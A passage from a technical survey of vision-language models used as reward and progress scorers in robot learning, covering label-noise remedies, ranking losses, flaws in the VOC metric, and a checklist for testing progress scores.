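and $x$ wins if the margin is positive. Suppose a model slightly prefers a drawer at 36 mm to one at 30 mm, worth 0.4 in log-odds, but gives a bonus of 1.0 to whichever image comes first. With the 36 mm image first, the log-odds in its favour are 1.4. With it second, they are −0.6, and the model picks the wrong drawer. The sum is 0.8, so the bonus cancels and the right drawer wins. Like TOPReward, this needs access to the model's token probabilities.

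Chang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-VL-8B on groups of eight generated images and measured what share of the gain from a perfect choice each way of asking recovered. Comparing every pair in one order recovered 47.7%. Comparing in both orders and counting only the votes recovered 56.1%, and adding the log-odds and a rule for resolving cycles raised this to 64.2%. Nobody has shown the same gain for robot attempts, but a team can have the model label a few dozen pairs in both orders and count the reversals before deciding whether to compare every pair twice.

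### Sending doubtful labels to a person

A wrong label can also give itself away by disagreeing with everything else the reward function has learned. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, use this in a method called PrefVLM. The first round of labels is nearly free because it comes from LIV, the image-and-text similarity model described earlier. LIV scores each frame of two 50-step clips against the task description, and the clip with the higher total wins. These labels are poor, so a filter compares each one with the current reward function's prediction. It computes the divergence

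$$D = -\ln P_\psi(\text{label}),$$

where $P_\psi(\text{label})$ is the probability that the reward function gives to the labelled winner under the Bradley-Terry model. Two thresholds then decide what happens to the label. The upper one is fixed at $3 \ln 10 \approx 6.9$. The lower one moves during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln \rho + \alpha \rho + \beta_t s.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that passed the filter last time, $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 to make the filter stricter. With $\rho = 0.5$, $s = 0.4$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the lower threshold is $0.69 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 1.34$, which gives the following rule.

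| Divergence | Probability the reward function gives the label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.34 | Above 26% | Keep the label |
| 1.34 to 6.9 | 0.1% to 26% | Ask a person, if the budget allows |
| Above 6.9 | Below 0.1% | Reverse the label and keep it |

The person's answers also train two small layers on top of LIV, which improves LIV's own labels. These layers also learn to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images. Without this action-prediction objective, success rates rose at first and then fell, because the policy reached situations unlike those the person had judged.

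On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. The filter did not work with no human labels, because the reward function then learns LIV's mistakes and the filter keeps the labels that agree with them. A method that checks labels against its own reward function needs reliable information from another source.

The same team extended the method in ROVED, described in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). They report needing 50 to 80% fewer annotations across eight tasks, with a 50% reduction on most tasks and 80% on opening a drawer. Starting from layers already adapted to a related task reduced the number further, from 25,000 labels to 2,500 in the best case.

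The label budgets in these experiments reached 30,000 per training run, so a program reading the simulator's reward probably supplied the labels instead of a person. Real people would also find the doubtful pairs hard. When Kadokawa and colleagues asked five people which of two walking robots was closer to a reference video, the participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs undecidable. The savings in real annotation time could therefore be smaller.

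A large VLM can take the person's place in ROVED. With Gemini 1.5 Pro labeling the doubtful cases, ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F on the tasks Ghosh and colleagues tried, using 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. Each Gemini query took about five seconds, compared with less than 0.009 seconds for a label from LIV, so halving the queries saves about 14 hours if they run one after another. However, no one then corrects the large model's mistakes.

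### Drawing the motion on the image

When the final image doesn't show how the robot got there, better filtering can't recover that information. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path onto the image. It records the gripper's position at every step, projects those positions onto the camera's view, and joins them with a line that darkens from bright yellow over time. In the example of the two open drawers, one image would show a single clean pull and the other a tangle of lines around the handle.

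The sketches raised GPT-4o's labelling accuracy from 68% to 84% on pairs of attempts with nearly identical end states, and also reduced errors on pairs that differed more. The program needs the camera's exact position and settings, and the sketch is harder to read when something hides part of the path. The sketch also shows only the gripper's path, so it wouldn't help tell a drawer at 30 mm from one at 36 mm.

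A simpler option is to send more frames. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frames of each clip because a single frame missed too much of the robot's behaviour. This needs no camera calibration, but each comparison contains six images instead of two.

VARP also changes how the program fits the reward function. To the usual loss on the labels, it adds

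$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agent}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[-R(\tau)\big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward of a rollout $\tau$ from the current policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Singh and colleagues intend this to keep the reward function from giving high rewards to unsuccessful behaviour as the policy changes. The formula doesn't obviously do that. Since $R$ is the learned reward itself, the fitting can lower this term by rewarding whatever the policy currently does, good or bad, and only the labels pull the other way.

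The term raised returns by 20 to 30% in tests on simulated walking and running. But the labels in those tests came from the simulator's true reward, so the results don't show whether the term protects against a VLM's mistakes. With GPT-4o's labels, VARP as a whole raised success on three manipulation tasks from below 50% to around 80%. That comparison changed the sketches and the extra term together, and the accuracy figures support the sketches more strongly than the term.

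### Making the attempts easier to tell apart

DAPPER changes the attempts themselves. In most preference-based methods, each policy is a slight update of the last one, so its attempts look much like the earlier ones. Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward function and compare its rollouts with those of earlier policies. They also train a second network, the discriminator, to predict from past answers whether the labeller will be able to decide between two rollouts. Its prediction guides the choice of pairs and forms part of the robot's reward:

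$$r = (1-\beta) R^H + \beta R^D,$$

with $R^H$ for the reward learned from preferences, $R^D$ for how easy the policy is to distinguish from earlier ones, and $\beta = 0.6$. The robot thus earns something for behaving in a recognisably new way.

In the VLM study, GPT-5 received three frames from each of three videos, a reference and two candidates, and judged which candidate was closer to the reference in body height and tilt. To counter GPT-5's overconfidence, the prompt required it to estimate both quantities in each frame, apply a statistical test, and answer "Can't decide" if neither difference was significant. Three frames per video is very little data for such a test. In the baseline, both candidates were attempts by the same policy.

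| | Baseline | DAPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a decision | 46.9% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy of the remaining labels | 61.9% | 84.7% |
| Smallest error from the target posture | 0.318 | 0.005 |

The baseline learned almost nothing, while DAPPER's error fell well below 0.02, the threshold for success. Both columns used the same labeller and prompt, so the difference in results came from the choice of what to compare. DAPPER's drawback is the computation it requires. Training each policy took 12 to 13 minutes in a fast simulator and yielded ten queries, so using the full budget of 1,000 queries would mean training 100 policies. Training from scratch that often would be impractical on a physical arm.

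### Ratings and a more tolerant loss

Rating each attempt separately avoids errors caused by the similarity of two attempts or by their order. Luu and colleagues still find that the ratings they collect are often wrong, and they handle these errors mainly through the loss they use to fit the reward function.

If a model assigns probabilities to "bad", "average" and "good", and $p$ is the probability it gives to the VLM's rating, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The absolute-error loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the VLM's rating and 0 for the others. The VLM's rating contributes $1-p$ and the other two together contribute another $1-p$, so the total is $2(1-p)$, which never exceeds 2.

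Suppose the VLM rates an image of a fully open drawer "bad" and the model correctly gives that rating a probability of only 0.01. The model gives the VLM's rating of a second image a probability of 0.5.

| Probability of the given rating | Cross-entropy loss | Absolute-error loss | Push from cross-entropy | Push from absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

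The last two columns show how strongly each label changes the score that determines the rating's probability: $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $2p(1-p)$ for absolute error. The absurd label changes the score more than any other label under cross-entropy, but hardly at all under absolute error.

Random mistakes do little harm under the absolute-error loss. The three probabilities add up to 1, so for any image the losses for the three possible ratings add up to 4. Ratings drawn evenly at random therefore add the same constant on average whatever the model predicts, and they don't change which predictions are best. This assumes that mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ratings, which isn't true if a VLM consistently misjudges one camera angle. The loss also gives less weight to correct labels to which the model assigns low probability, which can slow learning early on.

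In Luu and colleagues' experiments, changing the loss helped more than balancing the rating levels in each batch. Label smoothing, a common alternative that softens every label by a fixed amount, didn't help. They also tested their method on a real robot arm with 50 demonstrations per task. It opened a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a policy trained on a sparse reward and 23% for one that imitated the demonstrations.

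### Ranked lists

A VLM can also rank several images in one request. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best image, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ images ranked $\sigma^{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^{(K)}$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P_\psi\big[\sigma^{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^{(K)}\big] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r_\psi(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r_\psi(\sigma^{(j)})}.$$

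Suppose the reward function gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to images of a drawer at 54, 36 and 18 mm. The probability of choosing the 54 mm image first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) = 7.39/11.11 \approx 0.665$. The probability of then choosing the 36 mm image over the last one is $2.72/3.72 \approx 0.731$. The probability of the whole ranking is $0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49$. Fitting the reward function makes the VLM's rankings as probable as possible. With two images, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

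A program can also split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary pairwise loss. A ranking of four gives six pairs, and a ranking of five gives ten. Katkuri and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-5.6 Luna in the same experiments as the pairwise results above. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs, first for Plackett-Luce and then for splitting.

| Images per request | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
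|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Lists of four brought no clear gain over pairs. Standard errors reached 22 percentage points, and none of the differences between Plackett-Luce and splitting was significant after correcting for multiple tests. All the methods in the table made about 728 requests per run. Each list of four implies six comparisons, so lists supplied about 4,400 comparisons per run, against 728 for pairs. The extra comparisons should have helped if they were as good as those from pairs, which suggests that many were wrong or redundant.

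Other images in a list can affect which one the model ranks first, too. Chang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B three good images and added a fourth that it had judged worse than the top two. They repeated this with fifty different worse images for each set. In 40.1% of sets, the winner depended on which worse image they added, compared with 9.0% when they used fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image. Reordering a list of eight images changed the top choice in 62.5% of groups. Showing only two images per request removes the influence of other images, and asking in both orders removes most of the effect of order.

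Choosing the images more carefully had a much larger effect than changing the length of the list. Katkuri and colleagues ran a version of the drawer task that used only 182 requests in total, with one list of three images per round. Images picked at random gave an average success rate of 27% over three runs, and images from different stages of the task gave 93%. Three runs is a small sample, but the result fits DAPPER's finding that a labeller does better when the differences are easy to see.

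### Choosing a remedy

If someone can label pairs, a filter like ROVED's makes good use of their time. About 1,000 labels per task, roughly an hour's work, were enough for PrefVLM. If no person or more reliable model can label the doubtful pairs, it is better to leave the filter out, because it can lock in the reward function's early mistakes.

How much checking is practical depends on how long each query takes. Asking about each pair in both orders is an easy first step with a fast local model, but with a slow hosted model, the second query per pair can add many hours to a training run. Spreading the chosen images across the stages of the task requires no extra queries.

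None of these methods helps if the images don't show which attempt is better. A model shown the attempts in both orders can give the same wrong answer twice, and a loss that tolerates wrong labels can't recover the missing information. A single frame is enough to judge a drawer's position, but the model needs several frames to judge whether the robot yanked the drawer or pulled it smoothly. A drawn path helps with this only if it also shows speed.

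## Testing progress scores before relying on them

Value-Order Correlation (VOC) is the usual first test of a progress score because it needs no labels beyond the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames before scoring stops a model from getting a high VOC by counting them, but the model can still ignore the instruction. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer and the robot opens the upper one, a model that overlooks the word "middle" can give the attempt steadily rising scores, and therefore a VOC of 1, even though the robot made no progress on the task.

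### Correct scores that VOC marks down

The table compares the correct scores for four drawer videos with the scores from a program that ignores the pictures and always outputs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

| Video | Correct scores | VOC of the correct scores | VOC of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opens, with credit for reaching the handle | 0, 10, 30, 55, 80, 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle drawer opens, with credit only for drawer movement | 0, 0, 0, 33, 67, 100 | 0.94 | 1 |
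| Gripper slips off in frame 4, then succeeds | 0, 20, 40, 10, 50, 100 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Upper drawer opens instead | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 1 |

The program matches or beats the correct answer every time. In the second row, the correct scores lose points because they stay flat while the arm is still reaching. In the third, they lose points because they fall when the gripper slips. For this reason, *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does not use VOC on recordings with mistakes. In the last row, the scores never change, so there is no order to correlate.

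In repetitive tasks such as wiping, the images may not show which pass came first. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves several objects one after another, where the first and second grasps look nearly identical but occur at different stages of progress. A low VOC on such a video may mean only that the frames have no visible order.

### Tied scores

Models often give several frames the same score. For example, a model might score the drawer video 0, 0, 0, 50, 50 and 100. The VOC then depends on how the program ranks the tied frames.

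| Treatment of ties | Ranks | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier frame ranks lower | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 |
| Tied frames share their average rank | 2, 2, 2, 4.5, 4.5, 6 | 0.93 |
| Later frame ranks lower | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 6 | 0.71 |

The first row is easy to produce by accident. The VOC formula that Ma and colleagues give sorts the scores, and many sorting routines leave tied items in the order they arrive in. If the program has already put the frames back in their true order, tied frames count as correctly ordered even though the model gave them the same score. A model that answers 0 for every frame then gets a VOC of 1. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving tied values their average rank.

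Even when tied scores get their average rank, a model can reach a high VOC with very few distinct scores, as the 0.93 shows. *ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how finely a model's scores vary. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal bins and finds the largest $k$ for which the scores fall into at least half of the bins. The effective progress resolution is $\log_2 k$. A model that answers only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% can fill at most five bins, so $k$ is 10 and the resolution is about 3.3.

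Fine-grained scores can be wrong, so resolution is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested two trained reward models, Robometer and RoboDopamine, on manipulation videos from the RoboTwin simulator. Robometer had the higher resolution, 6.7 (about 105 bins) compared with 4.6 (about 24 bins), but its VOC was only 0.53, compared with 0.72 for RoboDopamine. They had to replace one of RoboDopamine's usual inputs with a blank image, which may have worsened its results.

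### VOC as a measure of dataset quality

Ma and colleagues also use VOC to judge recordings. If the model is good, they argue, a low VOC points to a problem with the recordings, so average VOCs could help a team decide which datasets to train a robot on. Their ranking of well-known datasets looks sensible. RT-1 (0.74), Dobb-E (0.53) and Bridge (0.51), which people recorded by operating robots or handheld grippers, score higher than QT-Opt (0.19) and RoboNet (−0.85), which robots collected with scripted or random movements. DROID, a large collection of household demonstrations, scores −0.01.

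These figures come from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues later ran GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro on some of the same datasets. The table shows results for all three models, with a dash where there is no result for a dataset.

| Dataset | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo PR2 fridge opening | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
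| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 | – |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 | – |
| TACO Play | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
| DROID | −0.01 | – | – |
| Stanford Kuka | −0.38 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| UIUC D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 | – |
| CMU Franka exploration | −0.74 | −0.21 | 0.62 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 | – |
| DLR grid clamp | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mostly give their highest scores to the same datasets. Six of Gemini 1.5 Pro's top seven are also in GPT-4o's top eight. Their scores differ more for the worst datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro gives a negative average to 13 datasets that GPT-4o also scored, and GPT-4o gives eight of those a positive average. The sign of a dataset's average can therefore depend on the model, not just on the recordings.

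RoboNet's −0.85 would be implausible even without the second column. Aimless movement should produce scores unrelated to the order of the frames and an average near 0. The likely cause is again the refusals and malformed answers that count as −1. If a share $f$ of the answers is unusable and the usable ones have an average VOC of $a$, the reported average is

$$(1-f)\,a - f.$$

If $a = 0.24$, the average that GPT-4o reached, RoboNet's −0.85 corresponds to $f \approx 0.88$, or 17 to 18 unusable answers out of 20. Ma and colleagues say the two models differ mainly in refusals and formatting. The bottom of the ranking therefore mostly reflects how often Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to answer.

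DROID's score of −0.01 is harder to judge. Twenty videos would average about that if the model refused seven and the other thirteen had an average VOC of 0.5, or if the model couldn't sort any of them. But Ma and colleagues looked at DROID recordings with low VOCs and found that many had poor camera angles or hid the arm and objects. They also cite earlier work in which removing DROID from the training data improved a robot policy. These findings give the low score some independent support, but it detects a poor view, so a flawless demonstration filmed from behind the robot's arm would get the same low VOC as a clumsy one.

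A low VOC is a good reason to watch some of a dataset's recordings before deciding whether to discard it. Anyone using the VOC this way should count unusable answers separately and compute the VOC from the rest, ideally with two different models. Of the datasets in the table, Stanford Kuka and TACO Play would be the first to inspect, because none of the three models could sort their frames.

### Swapping the instruction

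A tester can check whether a model uses the instruction by keeping the video the same and changing the text. Ma and colleagues did this with 13 tasks on the two-armed ALOHA robot, pairing the videos of each task with all 13 descriptions. The VOC was highest with the correct description for 9 of the 13 tasks, compared with about one expected from guessing. When the frames were in their original order, VOCs were high regardless of the description.

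In many mismatched pairs, the model refused to answer because the frames and the description were unrelated. Refusing is correct in this test, although refusals made the data look bad in the dataset ranking. VOC is also awkward to use here because it is undefined when a model correctly scores every frame 0. Comparing the scores at the end of each video avoids both problems.

Chen and colleagues took that approach with 20 tasks. They scored the end of each video under all 20 instructions, which gives a table with videos as rows and instructions as columns. They turned the scores into positive weights, then rescaled the rows and columns until each summed to 1 (Sinkhorn normalisation). The test result is the average weight on the matched video-instruction pairs.

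Suppose, in a two-drawer version, that the video of the middle drawer gets a weight of 8 with "open the middle drawer" and 4 with "open the upper drawer". The video of the upper drawer gets 2 and 4 with the same instructions, in that order. After rescaling, both matched pairs have a weight of 0.67 and the mismatched pairs have 0.33. Guessing would give 0.50.

With 20 tasks, guessing gives 0.05. TOPReward reached 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.376 with the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, while Robometer reached 0.149. Some of that gap may come from the conversion to weights, since a method with widely spread raw scores can put more weight on the matched pairs even if it ranks the instructions no better. Counting how often the correct instruction gets the highest score would remove that effect. Still, Robometer's weak result is consistent with earlier evidence: Luo and colleagues found that it scored an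 attempt on the upper drawer as highly as one on the middle drawer.

Pairing a video with an instruction for an unrelated task is an easy test, because a model can reject "fold the dress" just by detecting that the video contains no dress. A stricter test changes one word of the correct instruction. On a video of the middle drawer opening, the final score should be high for "open the middle drawer" and low for "open the upper drawer" or "close the middle drawer". This test needs no new recordings and is the most direct check for wrong-object failures.

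### Scoring failed rollouts

A model can pass the swap test and still give rising scores to any attempt that involves the right object. Scoring recordings of failed attempts can reveal this. Ma and colleagues used GVL's VOC to separate successes from failures in their simulated two-armed tasks, accepting an attempt if its VOC was at least 0.5. About half of the attempts were successes. Without an example in the prompt, 29% of the accepted attempts had failed. With one example, this fell to 15%, but the method still rejected 30% of the successes.

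Feng and colleagues tested scores on failures more directly, using real recordings from RoboFAC, a collection of successful and failed robot attempts. People labeled the point where each failed attempt goes wrong. The researchers find the first frame where the model's score reaches its maximum and measure its distance from the label as a share of the video. Suppose the gripper slips off the drawer handle after frame 4 and never recovers. If the scores keep rising until frame 6, the error is two of the five intervals between frames, or 0.4.

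The next table shows this error alongside two other measures. The last column is the Matthews correlation for judging whether an attempt succeeded, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Qwen3.5-27B is a general-purpose model, and the other three are trained reward models. None of the four was trained on examples from RoboFAC.

| Model | VOC on successes | Error in locating the failure | Success judgement |
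|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDopamine-8B | 0.91 | 0.227 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.62 | 0.127 | 0.57 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.49 | 0.200 | 0.67 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.41 | 0.122 | 0.45 |

A different model does best in each column. RoboDopamine has by far the best VOC but the largest error in locating when an attempt went wrong, so choosing by VOC would select the least accurate model on that measure. Robometer has the worst VOC but the smallest error. The success judgements come from the full test set, but the VOCs and failure locations come from only 100 videos, half of them failures. Small differences in those two columns therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.41 is large.

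Locating the peak is also an incomplete test, because it ignores how high the peak is. A model that gives 95% to a drawer stuck at 18 mm passes if its score stops rising at the right moment. The final score of each failed attempt should also be clearly below the final scores of successes. Near misses, such as a drawer that stops at 50 mm when success requires 54 mm, are particularly useful for checking this.

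### Errors followed by recovery

Robots also make mistakes and correct them, and a useful score should fall when the robot makes a mistake and rise again as it recovers. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced ReSTEP, a dataset for testing this. Its 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in all, show one kind of robot either turning parcels over and pushing them away or scanning medicine bottles and putting them in a basket. In 263 recordings the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and labels mark the frames where this happens. The robot eventually succeeds in every recording.

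The target score rises in a straight line within each stage of the task and falls during a mistake. If progress was rising by $\alpha$ per frame and had reached $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames began, the target falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. Afterwards it rises at whatever constant rate reaches the end of the stage on time. Suppose the pull on the drawer takes progress from 0.5 to 1 at 0.05 per frame. At 0.7 the gripper slips off, and it spends four frames fumbling. The target falls to 0.5, and if five frames remain in the stage, it then rises by 0.1 per frame.

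Lowering the target progress score during a mistake is a convention, and it can be wrong. When the gripper slips off a drawer, the drawer stays where it was, but the target drops as if the drawer had slid back. The target also drops by the same amount for a dropped bottle and a missed grasp that last equally long. The direction of the target during a mistake is therefore more trustworthy than its exact value.

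Wang and colleagues compared two models trained on these targets. SARM is an existing reward model that learns from labelled task stages. REMORA, their own model, keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each possible progress score. From the likely scores, it picks the one closest to its previous answer. They also tested a version of REMORA that reports the median of the predicted distribution. Mean absolute error (MAE) is on a scale from 0 to 1, and rank correlation compares predictions with the targets rather than with frame order.

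| Model | Parcels: MAE | Parcels: rank correlation | Bottles: MAE | Bottles: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA with the median | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

The two versions of REMORA are indistinguishable on parcels, but using the median nearly doubles the error on bottles. Only one of the 196 recordings in the parcel test set contains a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 in the bottle set. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this is good evidence that testing only on recordings without mistakes can miss a serious weakness.

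Even the bottle results probably understate the problem. Mistakes take up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle recordings, so a model that failed to detect any setbacks could still have a low average error. Computing the error separately for the frames marked as mistakes would show much more clearly how well a model handles setbacks. Wang and colleagues didn't test any prompted VLMs, so we don't know how well GVL or TOPReward would do on ReSTEP.

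### Comparing scores with human-annotated stages

None of the tests so far checks whether a score of 50% means the task is half done on an ordinary successful attempt. That check requires progress labels that don't depend on the frame count. Chen and colleagues calculated such labels from subtask boundaries that people marked in ManiRewardBench.

MAE measures how far the scores are from the labels. If the labels for the drawer are 0, 0, 0, 33, 67 and 100, the scores 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 are off by 17 points on average, and the scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are off by 32. Both sets of scores have a VOC of 1. Kendall's correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the labels. Chen and colleagues use tau-b, a version that corrects for ties. The table gives results for the 497 successful recordings.

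| Method | VOC | Kendall's correlation | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.858 | 0.126 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.771 | 0.194 |
| Robometer | 0.858 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.261 | 0.392 |

Robometer and TOPReward with the 32B model are almost tied on order, but Robometer's scores are noticeably closer to the labels. Kendall's correlation adds little to VOC here because all the recordings are successful, so the labels rise with time. It is more informative when the labels include setbacks.

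An MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline. When true progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 50% has an MAE of 0.25. GVL's MAE of 0.392 is worse than this baseline, so with this model its percentages are useless as a measure of how much of the task is done. A low MAE on successful attempts is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate on failed ones, particularly for TOPReward, because its scaling makes every video reach 100% at some point.

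### Where VLMs fail on a single image

Scores for a whole video can look reasonable because the model compares frames with one another. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by testing models on single images. Its benchmark, Progress-Bench, has 3,325 images from 240 recordings. The model sees a complete demonstration of the task, either as key frames or as written steps, and then one image from somewhere in the task. It must estimate the progress in that image or reply that the question has no answer.

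Most of the 14 models tested did poorly, and their scores tended to cluster. Some models answered 0% or 100% for almost everything, some stayed near 50%, and others repeated a few values. Qwen3-VL-2B's scores had no defined rank correlation with written demonstrations, which happens when a model gives every image in a recording the same score.

Scores tracked true progress much more closely when the demonstration was given as key frames than as written steps. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation with true progress of 0.89 with key frames and 0.56 with written steps. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.34. Key frames show the state of the scene, while written steps list actions whose combined effects the model has to work out. In one example, the robot handles the lid of a pot both before and after taking out a pumpkin. To tell the two moments apart, the model has to infer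 whether the pumpkin should still be in the pot.

Scores were also less accurate when the image came from a different viewpoint than the demonstration. The rank correlation for Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 0.84 to 0.51. GPT-5's correlation stayed at 0.89, but its average error rose from 14.6% to 20.5%, which a test of ordering alone would not have detected.

Zhang and colleagues also created unanswerable questions by altering the image or the demonstration so that the two no longer matched. Most models gave a percentage anyway. Intern3.5-VL-38B was relatively good at spotting them, but it also refused to answer 37% of the valid questions with key frames. A test of refusals therefore has to include valid questions too.

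Asking the model to find the closest step in the demonstration first and then adjust its score from there raised the rank correlation for Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.60 to 0.78 when the demonstration was shown as key frames. But it made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less accurate and more likely to refuse valid questions. Training worked better than prompting. ProgressLM-3B, a small model trained on 45,000 examples from other tasks, had a lower error than GPT-5 with both kinds of demonstration.

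The general-purpose models in this test date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. The tasks also progress steadily from start to finish, and the labels between key steps assume a constant speed. Progress-Bench therefore shows how models misread a single scene, but not how they handle retries.

### A checklist in order of effort

The tests needed depend on how the score will be used. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a score can rank attempts correctly even if its absolute value is meaningless, so someone who only wants to pick the best of several attempts can skip step 6 below. Using the score as a dense reward for training requires all seven steps. The test recordings should come from the same robot and cameras as the intended use. Small tests can only rule out common faults, since a model that passes all of 30 trials could still have a true failure rate as high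 as about 10%.

1. Count refusals, malformed answers and distinct scores. This catches a model that can't follow the format or gives nearly every frame the same number.
2. Compute the VOC on a few successful demonstrations, giving tied scores their average rank. A low value catches a model that can't follow the task or a camera that doesn't show it. A high value is only a reason to continue.
3. Change one word of the instruction and compare the final scores. This catches a model that rewards the right movement on the wrong object.
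4. Score failed attempts, including near misses. This catches scores that climb with time or effort whatever the outcome.
5. Mark the setbacks in attempts that later recover, and measure the error on those frames alone. This catches a model that keeps adding progress while the robot is losing it.
6. Label the stages of a few dozen attempts and compare the MAE with that of a constant 50%. This catches scores in the right order but on a distorted scale.
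7. Repeat the tests from a second camera position, and add some videos that have nothing to do with the instruction. This catches dependence on one viewpoint and a habit of giving a percentage when the question has no answer.

A model that passes can still fail later, because a policy in training produces behaviour that none of these recordings contain.

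## Choosing between a prompted model and a trained reward model

If a prompted model fails these tests, a team can prompt a stronger one or switch to a model trained to score robot attempts. This training mainly adds scored examples of failed and half-finished attempts, which are scarce because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

### Making failures out of successes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns successful recordings into failures by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Each example gets a score from 1 to 5 for the state of the scene at the end of the video. The table gives the paper's rubric, with invented examples that all come from one successful video of the middle drawer opening.

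| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | Full video, but the instruction is now "open the lower drawer" |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | Video cut when the drawer reaches 18 mm |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Full video, but the instruction is now "open the middle drawer and close the upper one" |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Video cut at 50 mm |
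| 5 | Every requirement met | Full video with the original instruction |

Changing the instructions takes several steps. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans new instructions under which the video would score 1 to 4. A small language model writes them, then GPT-5 mini checks the scores against the rubric and rejects any that don't fit. This process is too slow to repeat while a robot learns, so Lee and colleagues use it only to produce training data for a smaller model that scores a video in a single step.

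The successful videos come from Open X-Embodiment. Lee and colleagues added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of trials in which people graded robot policies. The dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, with different task descriptions in each group. The researchers used the training examples to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL.

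The next table shows what the artificial failures contribute to the smaller model. The figures are MAEs on the five-point scale.

| Training data | All test datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Changed instructions, no shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model considerably worse overall. Without them, every Open X-Embodiment example had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to anything resembling that collection. Adding only the examples with changed instructions returned the error to roughly its original level. The trained model beat the original only when the training data also included the shortened videos.

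Training on artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Some of the gain on the full test may therefore come from learning to recognise artificial failures, since the same procedure produced many of the test examples. But RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and the training data already included real failures from it. Artificial failures could still help on robots that have no real failure examples.

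### The January 2026 rankings

The 2,831 test examples form a public benchmark called RoboRewardBench. One person checked each example against the rubric, and Lee and colleagues discarded any whose score didn't fit. They then tested 22 models, including two of their own. The other 20 are all from 2025. The table shows some of the results.

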